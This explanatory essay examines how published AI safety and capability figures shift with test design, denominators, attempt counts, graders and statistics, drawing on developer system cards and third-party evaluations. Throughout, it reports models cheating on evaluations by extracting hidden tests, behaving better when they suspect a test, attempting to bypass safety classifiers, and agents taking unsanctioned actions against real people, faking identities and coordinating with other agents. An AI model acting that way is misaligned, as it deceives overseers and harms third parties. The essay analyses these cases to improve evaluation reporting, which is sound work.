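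A test written only in English also leaves out everyone who uses the model in another language. Anthropic ran its 2025 harmful-request test of Claude Opus 4.1 only in English, as part of what it called an abridged evaluation. Testing in one language is cheaper and makes the grading easier for staff to check, but it can understate the failure rate. If a model failed on 1% of requests in English and 5% in other languages, and 40% of its users' requests were in other languages, its overall failure rate would be 2.6%, while the English-only figure would be 1%. Outsiders can check for this problem by translating the test prompts and running them again. A rule could require separate rates for the main languages, as the EU already does for the accuracy of large platforms' automated moderation.

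### Which version of the product

A system card often covers several versions of one model. Anthropic released the same underlying model in September 2026 as both Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, according to its *System Card* (2026). Fable is for general use and has stricter safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is available to vetted customers. Anthropic says it ran its standard safety evaluations on Mythos, so most customers use a version with stricter safeguards than the one in those tests. It kept this arrangement in November, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

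Developers have good reason to test a model with its safeguards off, since filters can fail and somebody who steals the model can remove them. OpenAI runs its Production Benchmarks without system-level safeguards to check that the model's underlying behavior is safe enough. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard, that a developer can make a model look less dangerous by publishing only results with safeguards on, since users may later find a way around the safeguards.

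To show what a customer will experience, a developer has to test the finished product with its safeguards on. It should publish that result alongside the one with safeguards off. In Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the model without safeguards was somewhat more capable than its predecessor on most tests of cyberattack skills, but with safeguards the two were comparable. A reader who saw only one of those results would miss either the increase in the model's abilities or the fact that the safeguards had offset it.

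In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, published figures for an early version of Astra with OpenAI's classifiers for detecting dangerous cyber requests switched off. In a fully simulated environment, Astra carried out a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other organisations rely on, in 29.2% of runs. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the permitted scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 6.3% of runs.

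The 29.2% figure is for Astra without the classifiers, which OpenAI includes in the product. It doesn't show how many attacks the classifiers would stop, because the other figure comes from a different model. To measure that, the institute would have to run Astra through the same scenarios with the classifiers on.

OpenAI's own test ranked Sol and Astra in the opposite order. It gave each model a difficult or impossible task and recorded whether the model went beyond the authorised target. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Sol did so in 48% of cases when tested without production safeguards, and Astra in none. Both tests concern models that exceed their permitted scope, but a developer free to choose between them could report its new model as either a large improvement or a large step backwards.

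Besides safeguards, safety results also depend on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. The security company NeuralTrust notes that Claude Opus 5's safety results were consistently better with the system prompt from Anthropic's claude.ai website than without it. Companies that build their own products on the bare model don't get those instructions, so the website's failure rate would understate theirs. The tools a model can use matter too, because a model that can only write text can't delete a customer's files.

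Another setting is how long a model spends reasoning before it answers. In its GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI plotted performance at different levels of effort, which is more informative than one score at a level the developer chose.

The safeguards used in a test "with safeguards on" can change within a few months. In early testing of Fable 5.2, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests than with Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security. Anthropic says the new safeguards are just as robust. Readers could check a claim like that only if developers published the model and safeguard versions with each failure rate.

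### Harmful requests at OpenAI and Anthropic

Two tests of harmful requests show how little a percentage means without a description of its population:

| | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | Conversations based on difficult examples from real use | Single requests on topics in Anthropic's usage policy, including clear violations |
| Language | Not specified in OpenAI's description | English |
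| What counts as success | A response and actions that OpenAI's safety policies allow | A harmless response |
| Result | As good as GPT-5.6 Sol or better | 98.76% (± 0.29) |

Opus 4.1 failed on 1.24% (± 0.29) of the violating requests in Anthropic's set. Another company's model that failed on 5% of conversations like those in OpenAI's set might well be safer, because many of the requests in Anthropic's set were plain violations that a model can easily recognise. The ± 0.29 doesn't help with this comparison, because it measures how much the result might vary by chance and would be just as narrow if every request were too easy.

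Anthropic's figure also depends on how its test settings are weighted. The model gave a harmless response 98.45% of the time with standard thinking and 99.06% with extended thinking, in which it reasons at greater length. The overall 98.76% is the simple average of the two, so it gives both settings equal weight however often customers use them. The model failed about two-thirds more often with standard thinking (1.55%) than with extended thinking (0.94%).

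OpenAI explains clearly why its set is hard and what was switched off during the test, but its explanation doesn't give the number of conversations, the rule for deciding which were challenging enough, or the share from each country or language. Without those details, another developer couldn't build an equivalent set, and a regulator couldn't tell whether next year's set was easier.

OpenAI's tests for users under 18 also use difficult examples from real use, but with the protections for teenagers in place. The other scores in the same document come from the model without its safeguards, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

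### Test sets that change after publication

A test's population can change even when its name stays the same. In June 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems. The new version addressed errors in 42% of the problems, and the hardest tier went from 50 problems to 43. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on the corrected tier, which is about 42 problems out of 43. If the tier had included seven more problems whose answer keys were wrong, so that no correct solution could pass, the same 42 successes would have given a score of 84%.

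The reported share of flawed problems in a test set can mislead if it uses the wrong denominator. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of 500 programming problems. The audit examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%) had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. Those 82 problems are 16.4% of the whole benchmark, so it is wrong to cite the audit as finding that 59.4% of SWE-bench Verified is broken.

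OpenAI picked problems that models often failed, so its audit was also likely to find tests that were too strict. Tests that are too lenient would mostly be among the other 362 problems. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. It concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

Developers call this contamination, and they can avoid it by using newer cases. OpenAI did so with ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. After Astra scored 100%, OpenAI built a new set from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra scored 39.0% on the new set and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.5%, down from 78.5% on the old one, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

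The lower scores show how much the choice of cases can affect the score for a dangerous capability. A developer could describe Astra as succeeding on every case or on fewer than half. The lower scores don't prove that the models had memorised the old answers, because the new flaws may be harder to exploit. Neither of Astra's results came from the default product, since OpenAI's new set used a special level of access and noze notes that the highest scores were measured without the usual safeguards.

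A prescribed metric should also specify how to make smaller corrections, because defensible methods can produce different scores. Anthropic revised two scores for Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, after it discovered that the model had solved some problems in unintended ways. For a single agent, it marked three such solutions wrong without rerunning the problems, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. For a team of agents, it found 11 such solutions, removed the leaked answers and reran the problems. The team still solved eight, so its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. If Anthropic had marked all 11 wrong, the team's score would have been about 85.9%.

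Some changes are deliberate improvements. Anthropic updated part of its multi-turn tests for Claude Sonnet 5 to reflect new kinds of threat, and OpenAI revised some of its alignment tests less than three weeks after it published the Astra card. McCaslin and colleagues report that for an earlier model, o3, OpenAI turned a published multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols into open-ended questions to make it more realistic. The questions covered the same subject, but scores on the two versions can't be compared.

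Freezing a test forever would be worse than changing it, because developers would learn to pass it. When a test set changes, the developer can run at least one older model on both versions to show how much of the change in scores comes from the test. OpenAI did part of this in September by adding Astra's results on the revised alignment tests to an appendix. It also warns against comparing new scores with those in earlier system cards, because its policies, graders and test sets have changed.

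### Models that recognise a test

Even a carefully chosen set of test cases can fail to represent real use if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves better. Similarly, an inspector who visits a representative mix of departments still won't see an ordinary day if staff know the date in advance.

Suppose a model fails in 1% of cases when it suspects a test and 6% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 80% of the developer's cases, the published failure rate is

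0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 6% = 2.0%

Now suppose that in real use it wrongly suspects a test only 5% of the time. Its failure rate there is

0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 6% = 5.75%

The arithmetic is the same as for easy and hard cases, except that the weights now depend on how often the model classifies a case as a likely test, which the developer can't observe directly. If the next model classified 95% of the developer's cases as likely tests, the published rate would fall to 1.25%, but real users would be no safer.

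Anthropic measured this kind of effect in Claude Opus 4.6 by inhibiting the patterns inside the model that represent awareness of being evaluated, then running its automated audits of the model's behavior. According to the result quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, certain kinds of misaligned behavior increased modestly, particularly cooperation with harmful system prompts and misuse, while most other evaluations changed little. This kind of experiment is more convincing than comparing cases in which the model did and didn't mention a test, because those cases may differ in other ways. Still, interfering with a model's internal workings could also change its behavior for reasons unrelated to suspicion.

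The problem has probably grown since then. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said they suspected an evaluation more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their behavior in real use harder to predict. Some of the improvement in the sandbox test, from 39% for Mythos 5 to 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, could come from a better ability to recognize a test, but it's impossible to tell how much from the two percentages alone.

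OpenAI's latest models raise the same difficulty. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes findings from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but showed more signs of evaluation awareness. He argues that similar scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground. The imaginary model shows how that could happen. If its successor suspected a test in 90% of cases and still failed 1% of those, an unchanged published rate of 2.0% would mean it failed 11% of the cases it took to be real. The argument holds only if GPT-6.2 Astra behaves better when it suspects a test, which greater awareness alone doesn't establish.

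A developer could publish the share of cases in which the model showed signs of suspecting a test, along with the failure rate in the remaining cases. Both figures would be imperfect, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. OpenAI revised its Astra card in September to emphasise that it counts only cases in which the model writes about grading or monitoring in its reasoning. The true share could be higher, in which case the failure rate for the remaining cases would include some in which the model did suspect a test.

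Cases taken from real traffic should be harder for a model to recognise as tests than invented ones, which is another reason to include them. But a developer that replays an old conversation may have to simulate the user's replies or the computer system the model was working on, and the model may notice the simulation.

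## Choosing what to count and what to divide by

After a developer runs its chosen test cases, it has to turn the records into a number. That number depends partly on how the developer scores the runs and partly on chance.

### Runs, actions and tasks

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven AI models on two simulated computer networks. In each run, an agent (a model that works by itself over many steps) had to solve a hacking challenge. AISI left internet access on and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, so the test conditions differed from those of public use. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to approve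 it, but the maintainer refused.

AISI counted 19 such actions, which gives two rates:

10 ÷ 122 = 8.2% of runs

19 ÷ 122 = 15.6 actions per 100 runs

The 8.2% estimates the chance that a run goes wrong under these conditions. The 15.6 isn't a percentage, since one run can contain many actions and the figure could exceed 100. Somebody deciding whether to leave an agent unattended would mostly want the share of runs, while somebody cleaning up afterwards would want the number of actions.

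Actions are harder to count than runs. If an agent creates three fake identities and sends one message from each, an evaluator could record one action, three or six. AISI says its 19 cases weren't separate incidents and came mainly from a single sustained line of activity by one agent. A run has a clear beginning and end, so it is a better unit for a prescribed metric, as long as runs are similar in length. An agent that works for three days has many more chances to misbehave than one that stops after an hour.

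Tasks would be a poor denominator here because there were only two, and one bad run on each would produce a failure rate of 100%.

To compare the models, a reader needs the number of runs for each one. AISI gives those for the two models that misbehaved. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from one run, so the other nine runs must belong to Anthropic's Mythos 5:

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Actions per 100 runs |
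|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (20.9%) | 39.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (2.9%) | 5.7 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 122 | 10 (8.2%) | 15.6 |

The overall 8.2% doesn't describe any of the models well. It would have been higher if AISI had run Mythos 5 more often, and lower if it had run the five other models more often. The bare counts of 17 and 2 actions are not too misleading here, because the two models had similar numbers of runs. If the 17 actions had come from 430 runs, Mythos 5 would have had 4.0 actions per 100 runs, fewer than Sol.

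The name of the unit can vary too. AISI calls the 122 runs on its web page but "evaluation attempts" in its technical paper, as quoted by Willison (2026). This is unlikely to confuse anyone, but in other tests an "attempt" is one of many tries within a run.

### Repeated attempts

If a model fails with probability *p* on each attempt, it gets through one attempt safely with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, it gets through *k* attempts safely with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

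1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model fails on 2% of attempts, the chance of at least one failure is 18.3% over 10 independent attempts and 86.7% over 100. A developer could publish any of these three figures for the same model.

The formula's assumption that attempts are independent is a strong one. If the model always fails on the same 2% of cases and never on the rest, a hundred attempts at each case break no more cases than one attempt does. Real tests fall between this extreme and full independence. Whenever some cases are easier to break than others, the formula overestimates the share of cases that fail at least once, even if repeated attempts at any one case are independent. In the earlier example of 30 failures in 1,000 attempts, the formula predicts that 26% of tasks would fail at least once in ten runs, but only 20% did.

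A rate measured on first attempts can also understate the danger, because an attacker who learns from each refusal may do much better on the tenth attempt than on the first.

Published results show how far off the formula can be. They come from tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in something an agent will read, such as an email. The Claude Opus 4.5 figures are from 2025, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The others come from a newer test in Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5:

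| Model | Success at one attempt | Number of attempts | Reported success | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 37.6% |

The formula predicts the attacker's success rate against Opus 4.5 fairly well at ten attempts but poorly at a hundred, presumably because by then the attacker has broken most of the easy cases and further attempts on the hard ones mostly fail. A regulator therefore can't calculate the other success rates from a single reported one, and the developer has to measure the rate at each number of attempts.

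The number of attempts also affects comparisons between models. Sol is about 15 times as vulnerable as Opus 5 at one attempt and 10 times as vulnerable at fifteen attempts. A developer that wanted to exaggerate its model's relative safety could compare its own model at one attempt with a rival's at fifteen.

Anthropic's card also includes a harder test of coding agents, in which an automated attacker gets 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. With extended thinking on and no extra safeguards, 7.03% of attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded. These roughly 560 successful attacks all occurred in 23 of the 40 scenarios (57.5%). If the attempts had been independent and equally difficult, practically every scenario would have had at least one successful attack.

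The rate per attempt and the rate per scenario can move in opposite directions. Anthropic repeated the test with probes, which inspect what the agent reads for hidden instructions. For Mythos 5, the probes lowered the success rate from 0.45% of attempts to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11. Some of this divergence is probably chance, but readers can see it only because Anthropic published both figures.

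In the same card, the browser-agent test gives the attacker ten attempts per scenario, and the coding test gives twenty times as many. Opus 5 failed at least once in 11 of 129 browser scenarios (8.5%) and 13 of 40 coding scenarios (32.5%). The coding rate is higher because the attacker had more attempts. Opus 5 failed in 3.70% of browser attempts and 0.56% of coding attempts, so the scenario figures don't show that it is safer in a browser.

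A task with more completions is also more likely to include an attempt to get around safeguards. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in less than 0.01% of the completions it monitored internally. A completion is usually one response from the model, and an agent may produce hundreds of them in one task. At a rate of 0.01%, a task with 200 independent completions would have about a 2% chance of including an attempt. The misbehavior is probably concentrated in a few difficult tasks, so the real share of tasks with an attempt is likely lower, but nobody can calculate it from the rate per completion.

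Developers sometimes combine repeated runs in ways that hide the worst one. In the earlier example, a developer could count a task as failed only if the model failed in more than half of its ten runs. With 30 failures spread over 20 tasks, at most two tasks could count as failed, so the failure rate would drop from 20% to 2% or less. For a dangerous capability, the equivalent choice is between reporting the typical score and the best one. Anthropic tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training could run a covert influence campaign, and reported the median score of eight attempts. The median was 29.5 out of 32 in the vote suppression scenario. At least four attempts scored at least that high, and someone running a real campaign could keep the best attempt.

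A rule could avoid most of these problems by setting the numbers of attempts in advance, say 1, 10 and 100, and requiring a result for each. Ulurmak and Kurban also call for results at numbers of attempts fixed before the test. In June 2026 VentureBeat compared the documents for four companies' models and found that only Anthropic showed how prompt injection success rose with more attempts, while OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5.

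### Runs that a developer throws out

Some runs don't produce a clear result because the software crashes, the model runs out of time, or the model reaches the right answer by cheating. The developer has to count these runs as failures or successes, or leave them out.

In a recent example, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its *50% time horizon*, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (eWeek, 2026) explains that the horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself runs. A model with a two-hour horizon would succeed about half the time on programming tasks that take a person two hours.

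Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests METR would use to mark its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

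METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model and its runs are the same. The choice of method also affects Sol's rank. METR had estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, so Sol is behind it on the first method and far ahead on the third.

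A cheating run can reasonably be counted as a failure or a success. It is a failure because the model didn't do what the task asked. But the model might have been able to solve the task honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut, in which case 11.3 hours is too low. Counting the run as a success gives the model credit for exploiting a flaw in the test, and most real work doesn't contain a hidden answer.

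Dropping runs in which the model cheated would be neutral only if cheating were unrelated to the difficulty of the task. METR found that dropping these runs left it with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks in the test suite are meant to take a person 16 hours or longer. The upper limit of 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, suggests that the remaining data barely constrain the estimate.

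METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. The figures depended too heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating, and the highest was well outside the range where its tasks give reliable results. The wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. METR used other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, to conclude that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models.

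Cheating makes the score on a capability test hard to interpret, but it may be the behavior a safety test should count. Suppose that in 100 runs, a model solves 50 tasks without cheating, fails 30 without cheating and cheats on 20. Its success rate is 50% if the developer counts the cheating runs as failures, 62.5% if it excludes them and 70% if it counts them as successes. But if the developer excludes those 20 runs as invalid and then reports how often the model broke the rules in the remaining 80, it will report a rate of zero.

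A disclosure rule should therefore list, before anyone sees the results, the permitted reasons for dropping a run, such as a crash caused by the testing software. The developer should publish how many runs it dropped for each reason, so that readers can calculate a range, as they can for the unclassified applicants in New York's hiring audits. Publishing the cheating rate would also be useful. METR's post ranks Sol's rate against other models' but doesn't give a number.

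All of this applies only to cheating that is detected. If Sol cheated in ways that METR missed, METR counted those runs as legitimate successes in the 11.3-hour estimate.

### Graders that make mistakes

A developer with 10,000 answers to check usually has another AI model grade them instead of having people read them all. This method is called "LLM-as-a-judge". The grader can miss a failure or flag an answer that was fine.

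Suppose a model gives unsafe answers 1% of the time. The grader catches 90% of the unsafe answers (its *sensitivity*) and passes 98% of the safe ones (its *specificity*). Out of 10,000 answers, 100 are unsafe, and the grader catches 90 of them. It also wrongly flags 2% of the 9,900 safe answers, which is 198. The grader flags 288 answers in total, so the developer reports a failure rate of 2.9%.

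The general formula appears in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026). Applied to failures, it is:

reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

With the numbers above, that is 0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0288.

This grader nearly triples the measured failure rate, even though it sounds fairly good, and more than two-thirds of the answers it flags are harmless. Good answers outnumber bad ones by 99 to 1, so even with a small error rate on the good ones, wrongly flagged answers outnumber correctly flagged ones. When failures are common, the same grader understates them. With a true rate of 30%, the measured rate would be 28.4%. The two kinds of error cancel out at a true rate of about 17%, but most published safety failure rates are well below that.

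Grader error also makes improvements look smaller. If a new model halved the true failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, the reported rate would fall only from 2.9% to 2.4%. A developer could lower its figure more by keeping the original model and switching to a more lenient grader. If that grader wrongly flagged 1% of good answers instead of 2%, the reported rate would fall to 1.9%.

If the grader's error rates are known, a reader can undo the damage by rearranging the formula:

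true rate = (reported rate − false flag rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false flag rate)

The false flag rate is 1 minus the specificity, or 0.02, and the calculation (0.0288 − 0.02) ÷ (0.90 − 0.02) recovers the 1%. The developer finds the error rates by having people grade a sample of the same answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) calls this graded sample a calibration dataset.

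When failures are rare, a small error in the estimated false flag rate can change the corrected figure a lot. The developer would calculate a true failure rate of 2.1% if it believed the false flag rate was 1%, but 0.4% if it believed the rate was 2.5%. Telling 1% from 2.5% takes many hundreds of human-graded answers. Sensitivity is even harder to measure, because a random sample of 300 answers would contain only about three real failures. The developer would have to add failures from elsewhere, and the grader might find those easier or harder to spot.

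A grader that works well on one model's answers may do badly on another's. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) tested two graders on several sets of answers and found that their accuracy varied substantially. So a developer can't measure a grader's errors once and apply the same correction to every later model.

Some tests avoid the problem by checking what happened instead of judging what the model wrote. In Anthropic's browser test, a program inside the simulated environment checks whether the attack succeeded. This works for events that leave a trace, such as a stolen file, but it wouldn't work for advice about medication.

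A more accurate grader won't resolve disagreement over what counts as unsafe. Anthropic describes a test conversation in which a user kept asking Mythos 5.1 for a list of political supporters with made-up identities. The model kept refusing, but it explained in prose how someone could put such a list together. One careful grader might call that a refusal and another a failure. A disclosure rule needs written criteria for partial help, preferably with examples. A developer could also publish how often two human graders disagree.

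### How much could be luck

If a model has no failures in 300 independent trials, the result is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1%. Statisticians conventionally rule out rates that would produce a result this extreme less than 5% of the time. At a true rate of 1%, the chance of seeing no failures is 0.99^300, or 4.9%.

When no failures occur, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a rough upper limit for the failure rate. To support a claim that the rate is below 0.1%, a developer needs about 3,000 trials without a failure, and for 0.01%, about 30,000.

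A *confidence interval* expresses this kind of uncertainty as a range. A 95% interval comes from a method that would capture the true rate in 95% of repetitions of the test. Developers often calculate it as the measured rate plus or minus

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where *p* is the measured rate and *n* is the number of trials. The formula breaks down near zero, which is where developers hope their failure rates will be. If there are no failures, *p* is zero and so is the margin, as if the test had proved the model perfectly safe.

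In Anthropic's September 2026 card, for example, Mythos 5.1 gave a harmless response to 99.67% (± 0.66) of 300 harmful requests about elections, which works out as one failure. With the instructions used on Anthropic's website, the same underlying model scored 100%, and the card gives no margin. The range for the first score extends to 100.33%, which is impossible. An exact calculation puts the failure rate for that result between about 0.01% and 1.8%. The 100% score is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1%, so the two results hardly differ. Anthropic notes that it ignores the margin of error when it marks the best score in its tables.

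Many researchers don't report uncertainty. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

These calculations treat all trials as independent, but often they aren't. In another test in the same card, Anthropic ran 61 malicious requests ten times on each model, for 610 trials per model. Mythos 5.1 refused in 90.3% of them. If all 610 were independent, the margin of error would be about 2.3 percentage points. But a model that refuses a request once will probably refuse it again, so the tenth run of a request adds much less evidence than a new request would. If the ten runs of each request always agreed, Anthropic would have only 61 independent results, and the margin would be 7.4 points.

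Statisticians estimate where a test lies between those extremes with an effective sample size:

effective trials = total trials ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here *m* is the number of runs per request and *ρ* (rho) measures how strongly runs of the same request agree, from 0 for no more than chance to 1 for always. If *ρ* were 0.5, Anthropic's 610 trials would give as much information as about 111 independent trials, and the margin of error would be 5.5 points. Claude Opus 5 refused 83.6% of the time in this test, 6.7 points less than Mythos 5.1. The difference is clear if the trials are independent but doubtful if runs of the same request nearly always agree. Because both models were given the same requests, comparing them request by request would be a better test than comparing their totals, but readers would need the results for each request.

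Different requests can be related too. If a developer writes 300 test cases by rewording 30 originals, it has much less than 300 cases' worth of evidence. Opus 5's results in Anthropic's test of agents that operate a computer screen have the same limitation, because all its failures came from one of the 14 scenarios. When Anthropic switched on its probes with extended thinking off, the failure rate rose from 0.39% to 0.43%, or one more successful attack in 2,800 attempts, which Anthropic rightly calls noise.

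AISI's runs weren't independent either. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it left. If the runs had been independent, the 95% interval for the share of bad runs would be about 10% to 36% for Mythos 5 and 0.1% to 15% for Sol. Because they weren't, the real uncertainty is greater than even these wide intervals.

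A confidence interval also doesn't correct for a biased grader. In the example with 10,000 answers, the interval around the reported 2.9% would run from about 2.6% to 3.2%, well above the true 1%. A larger test would make the interval narrower and even more misleading. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* divided its data at random 1,000 times and found that, for some combinations of grader and test data, the uncorrected 90% intervals never contained the true value. After correction for the grader's errors, the intervals contained it about as often as they should.

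### How each choice moves the figure

Most of the disclosures in this table are counts that a developer already has in its test records. The main exception is the grader's error rates, which require people to check a sample.

| Choice | Effect on the published figure | Disclosure that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Count a task as failed if any attempt fails, instead of counting attempts | Usually raises the failure rate | Number of failures and attempts for each task |
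| Count a task as failed only if most attempts fail | Usually lowers the failure rate | Number of failures and attempts for each task |
| Count unsafe actions instead of unsafe runs | Raises the figure if some runs contain several actions | Both counts, and the definition of an action |
| Pool several models | Lowers the figure for the worst model and raises it for the best | Runs and failures for each model |
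| Allow more attempts per case | Raises the share of cases that fail at least once | Results at several fixed numbers of attempts |
| Report the median score for a dangerous capability instead of the best | Lowers the apparent danger | Every score, or at least the median and the best |
| Drop runs in which the model cheated | Lowers the rate of rule-breaking, and raises the capability score compared with counting them as failures | Number of runs dropped for each reason, and the result with them included |
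| Use a grader that wrongly flags good answers | Raises the failure rate, most of all when failures are rare | False flag rate, and the size of the human-graded sample |
| Use a grader that misses failures | Lowers the failure rate | Share of known failures that the grader catches |
| Treat partial help as a refusal | Lowers the failure rate | Written grading criteria, with examples |
| Run few trials | Can move the figure either way, and makes zero failures more likely | Number of trials, and an upper limit even when there are no failures |
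| Treat related trials as independent | Leaves the rate alone but makes it look more certain | Number of distinct cases, runs per case, and results for each case |

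## Turning incidents in real use into rates

In a test, the developer knows how many runs it made. Once the product is on sale, the developer might learn of 50 harmful incidents in a year without knowing how many chances there were for one to happen. This number of chances, the *exposure*, is the denominator of any incident rate.

Suppose a product had 50 recorded incidents last year and 100 this year. If people used it 10 million times last year and 40 million times this year, the rate fell from 5 to 2.5 per million uses. If they used it 10 million times in both years, the rate doubled. Santoro (2026) writes in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that better detection or reporting could also double the count. Without knowing how much people used the product, all these explanations are consistent with the data.

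Exposure is hard to measure for most AI products. Self-driving cars are an exception because companies can count miles, though a mile is riskier in some places than in others. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but nobody knows how many individual hiring decisions AI influences.

### Three denominators in health care

Hospitals already record adverse events, but Santoro says no major regulator has a method for turning those counts into rates for AI-assisted care. He considers three possible denominators:

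- Each model output, such as a risk score or a diagnostic prediction, whether or not a clinician sees it.
- Each AI-assisted decision, in which the system makes a recommendation and a clinician responds to it.
- Each patient encounter during which an AI system is active in any way.

Imagine two hospitals that each record 24 harms in a year. Every harm followed a clinician's response to an AI recommendation, so all 24 belong in each row:

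| Denominator | Hospital A | Harms per 1,000 | Hospital B | Harms per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model outputs | 4,000,000 | 0.006 | 2,000,000 | 0.012 |
| AI-assisted decisions | 60,000 | 0.4 | 48,000 | 0.5 |
| Patient encounters | 20,000 | 1.2 | 40,000 | 0.6 |

Hospital A looks safer per output and per decision, while Hospital B looks safer per encounter, perhaps because it also runs its AI during thousands of routine visits in which the AI does very little. Encounters are the easiest of the three to estimate from existing records, but Santoro objects that counting them gives trivial uses the same weight as those in which AI drove the main clinical judgment.

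Outputs are the easiest denominator to inflate. If a program recalculates every patient's risk score twice an hour instead of once, it produces twice as many outputs. If nobody acts on the extra scores, the number of harms stays the same and the rate per output halves. Hospitals would also struggle to trace a harm to a particular output, since one stay can generate hundreds.

AI-assisted decisions are probably the best choice for a disclosure rule, because they are where AI affects treatment. Most electronic health records don't yet flag them, but Santoro thinks better logging could solve that. Even then, the count would leave out missed warnings, which are an important type of failure. If a system fails to warn a doctor about an infection, it makes no recommendation, so there is no AI-assisted decision to count. A hospital would have to report missed warnings separately, perhaps per encounter.

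Santoro argues that each denominator also implies a different view of who is responsible. This could mean that a rate per output draws attention to the company that made the software, a rate per decision to the clinicians who use it, and a rate per encounter to the hospital that chose where to install it.

He also wants the denominator broken down by race, gender, insurance status and type of care. Suppose 12 of Hospital A's 24 harms came from 10,000 decisions about uninsured patients. The rate for those patients is 1.2 per 1,000 decisions, five times the 0.24 for everyone else. To calculate these rates, the hospital has to record insurance status for all 60,000 decisions, including those that caused no harm.

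### Whether the AI caused the harm

A rate of 0.4 harms per 1,000 AI-assisted decisions doesn't show that AI caused any of the harms, since patients also come to harm without AI. Santoro treats causation as a separate problem that better counting can't solve, because it requires a controlled comparison with unassisted care.

Comparing harm rates with and without AI could easily mislead, because clinicians might consult the system mainly about their most complicated patients, who would have come to harm more often anyway. If Hospital A's unassisted decisions led to 0.2 harms per 1,000, AI would appear to double the risk, even if the difference came from the patients. The hospital could test whether AI raises the risk by choosing at random which wards get the system first.

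A disclosure rule can't reasonably require every hospital to run such a trial, but it can require each one to publish its count of harms and its exposure, and to describe the result as harms that *followed* AI-assisted decisions.

### OpenAI's figures on users in crisis

AI developers rarely publish rates from real use. An exception is OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated how many ChatGPT users showed signs of a mental health crisis or of unhealthy attachment to the chatbot:

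| Possible signs of | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
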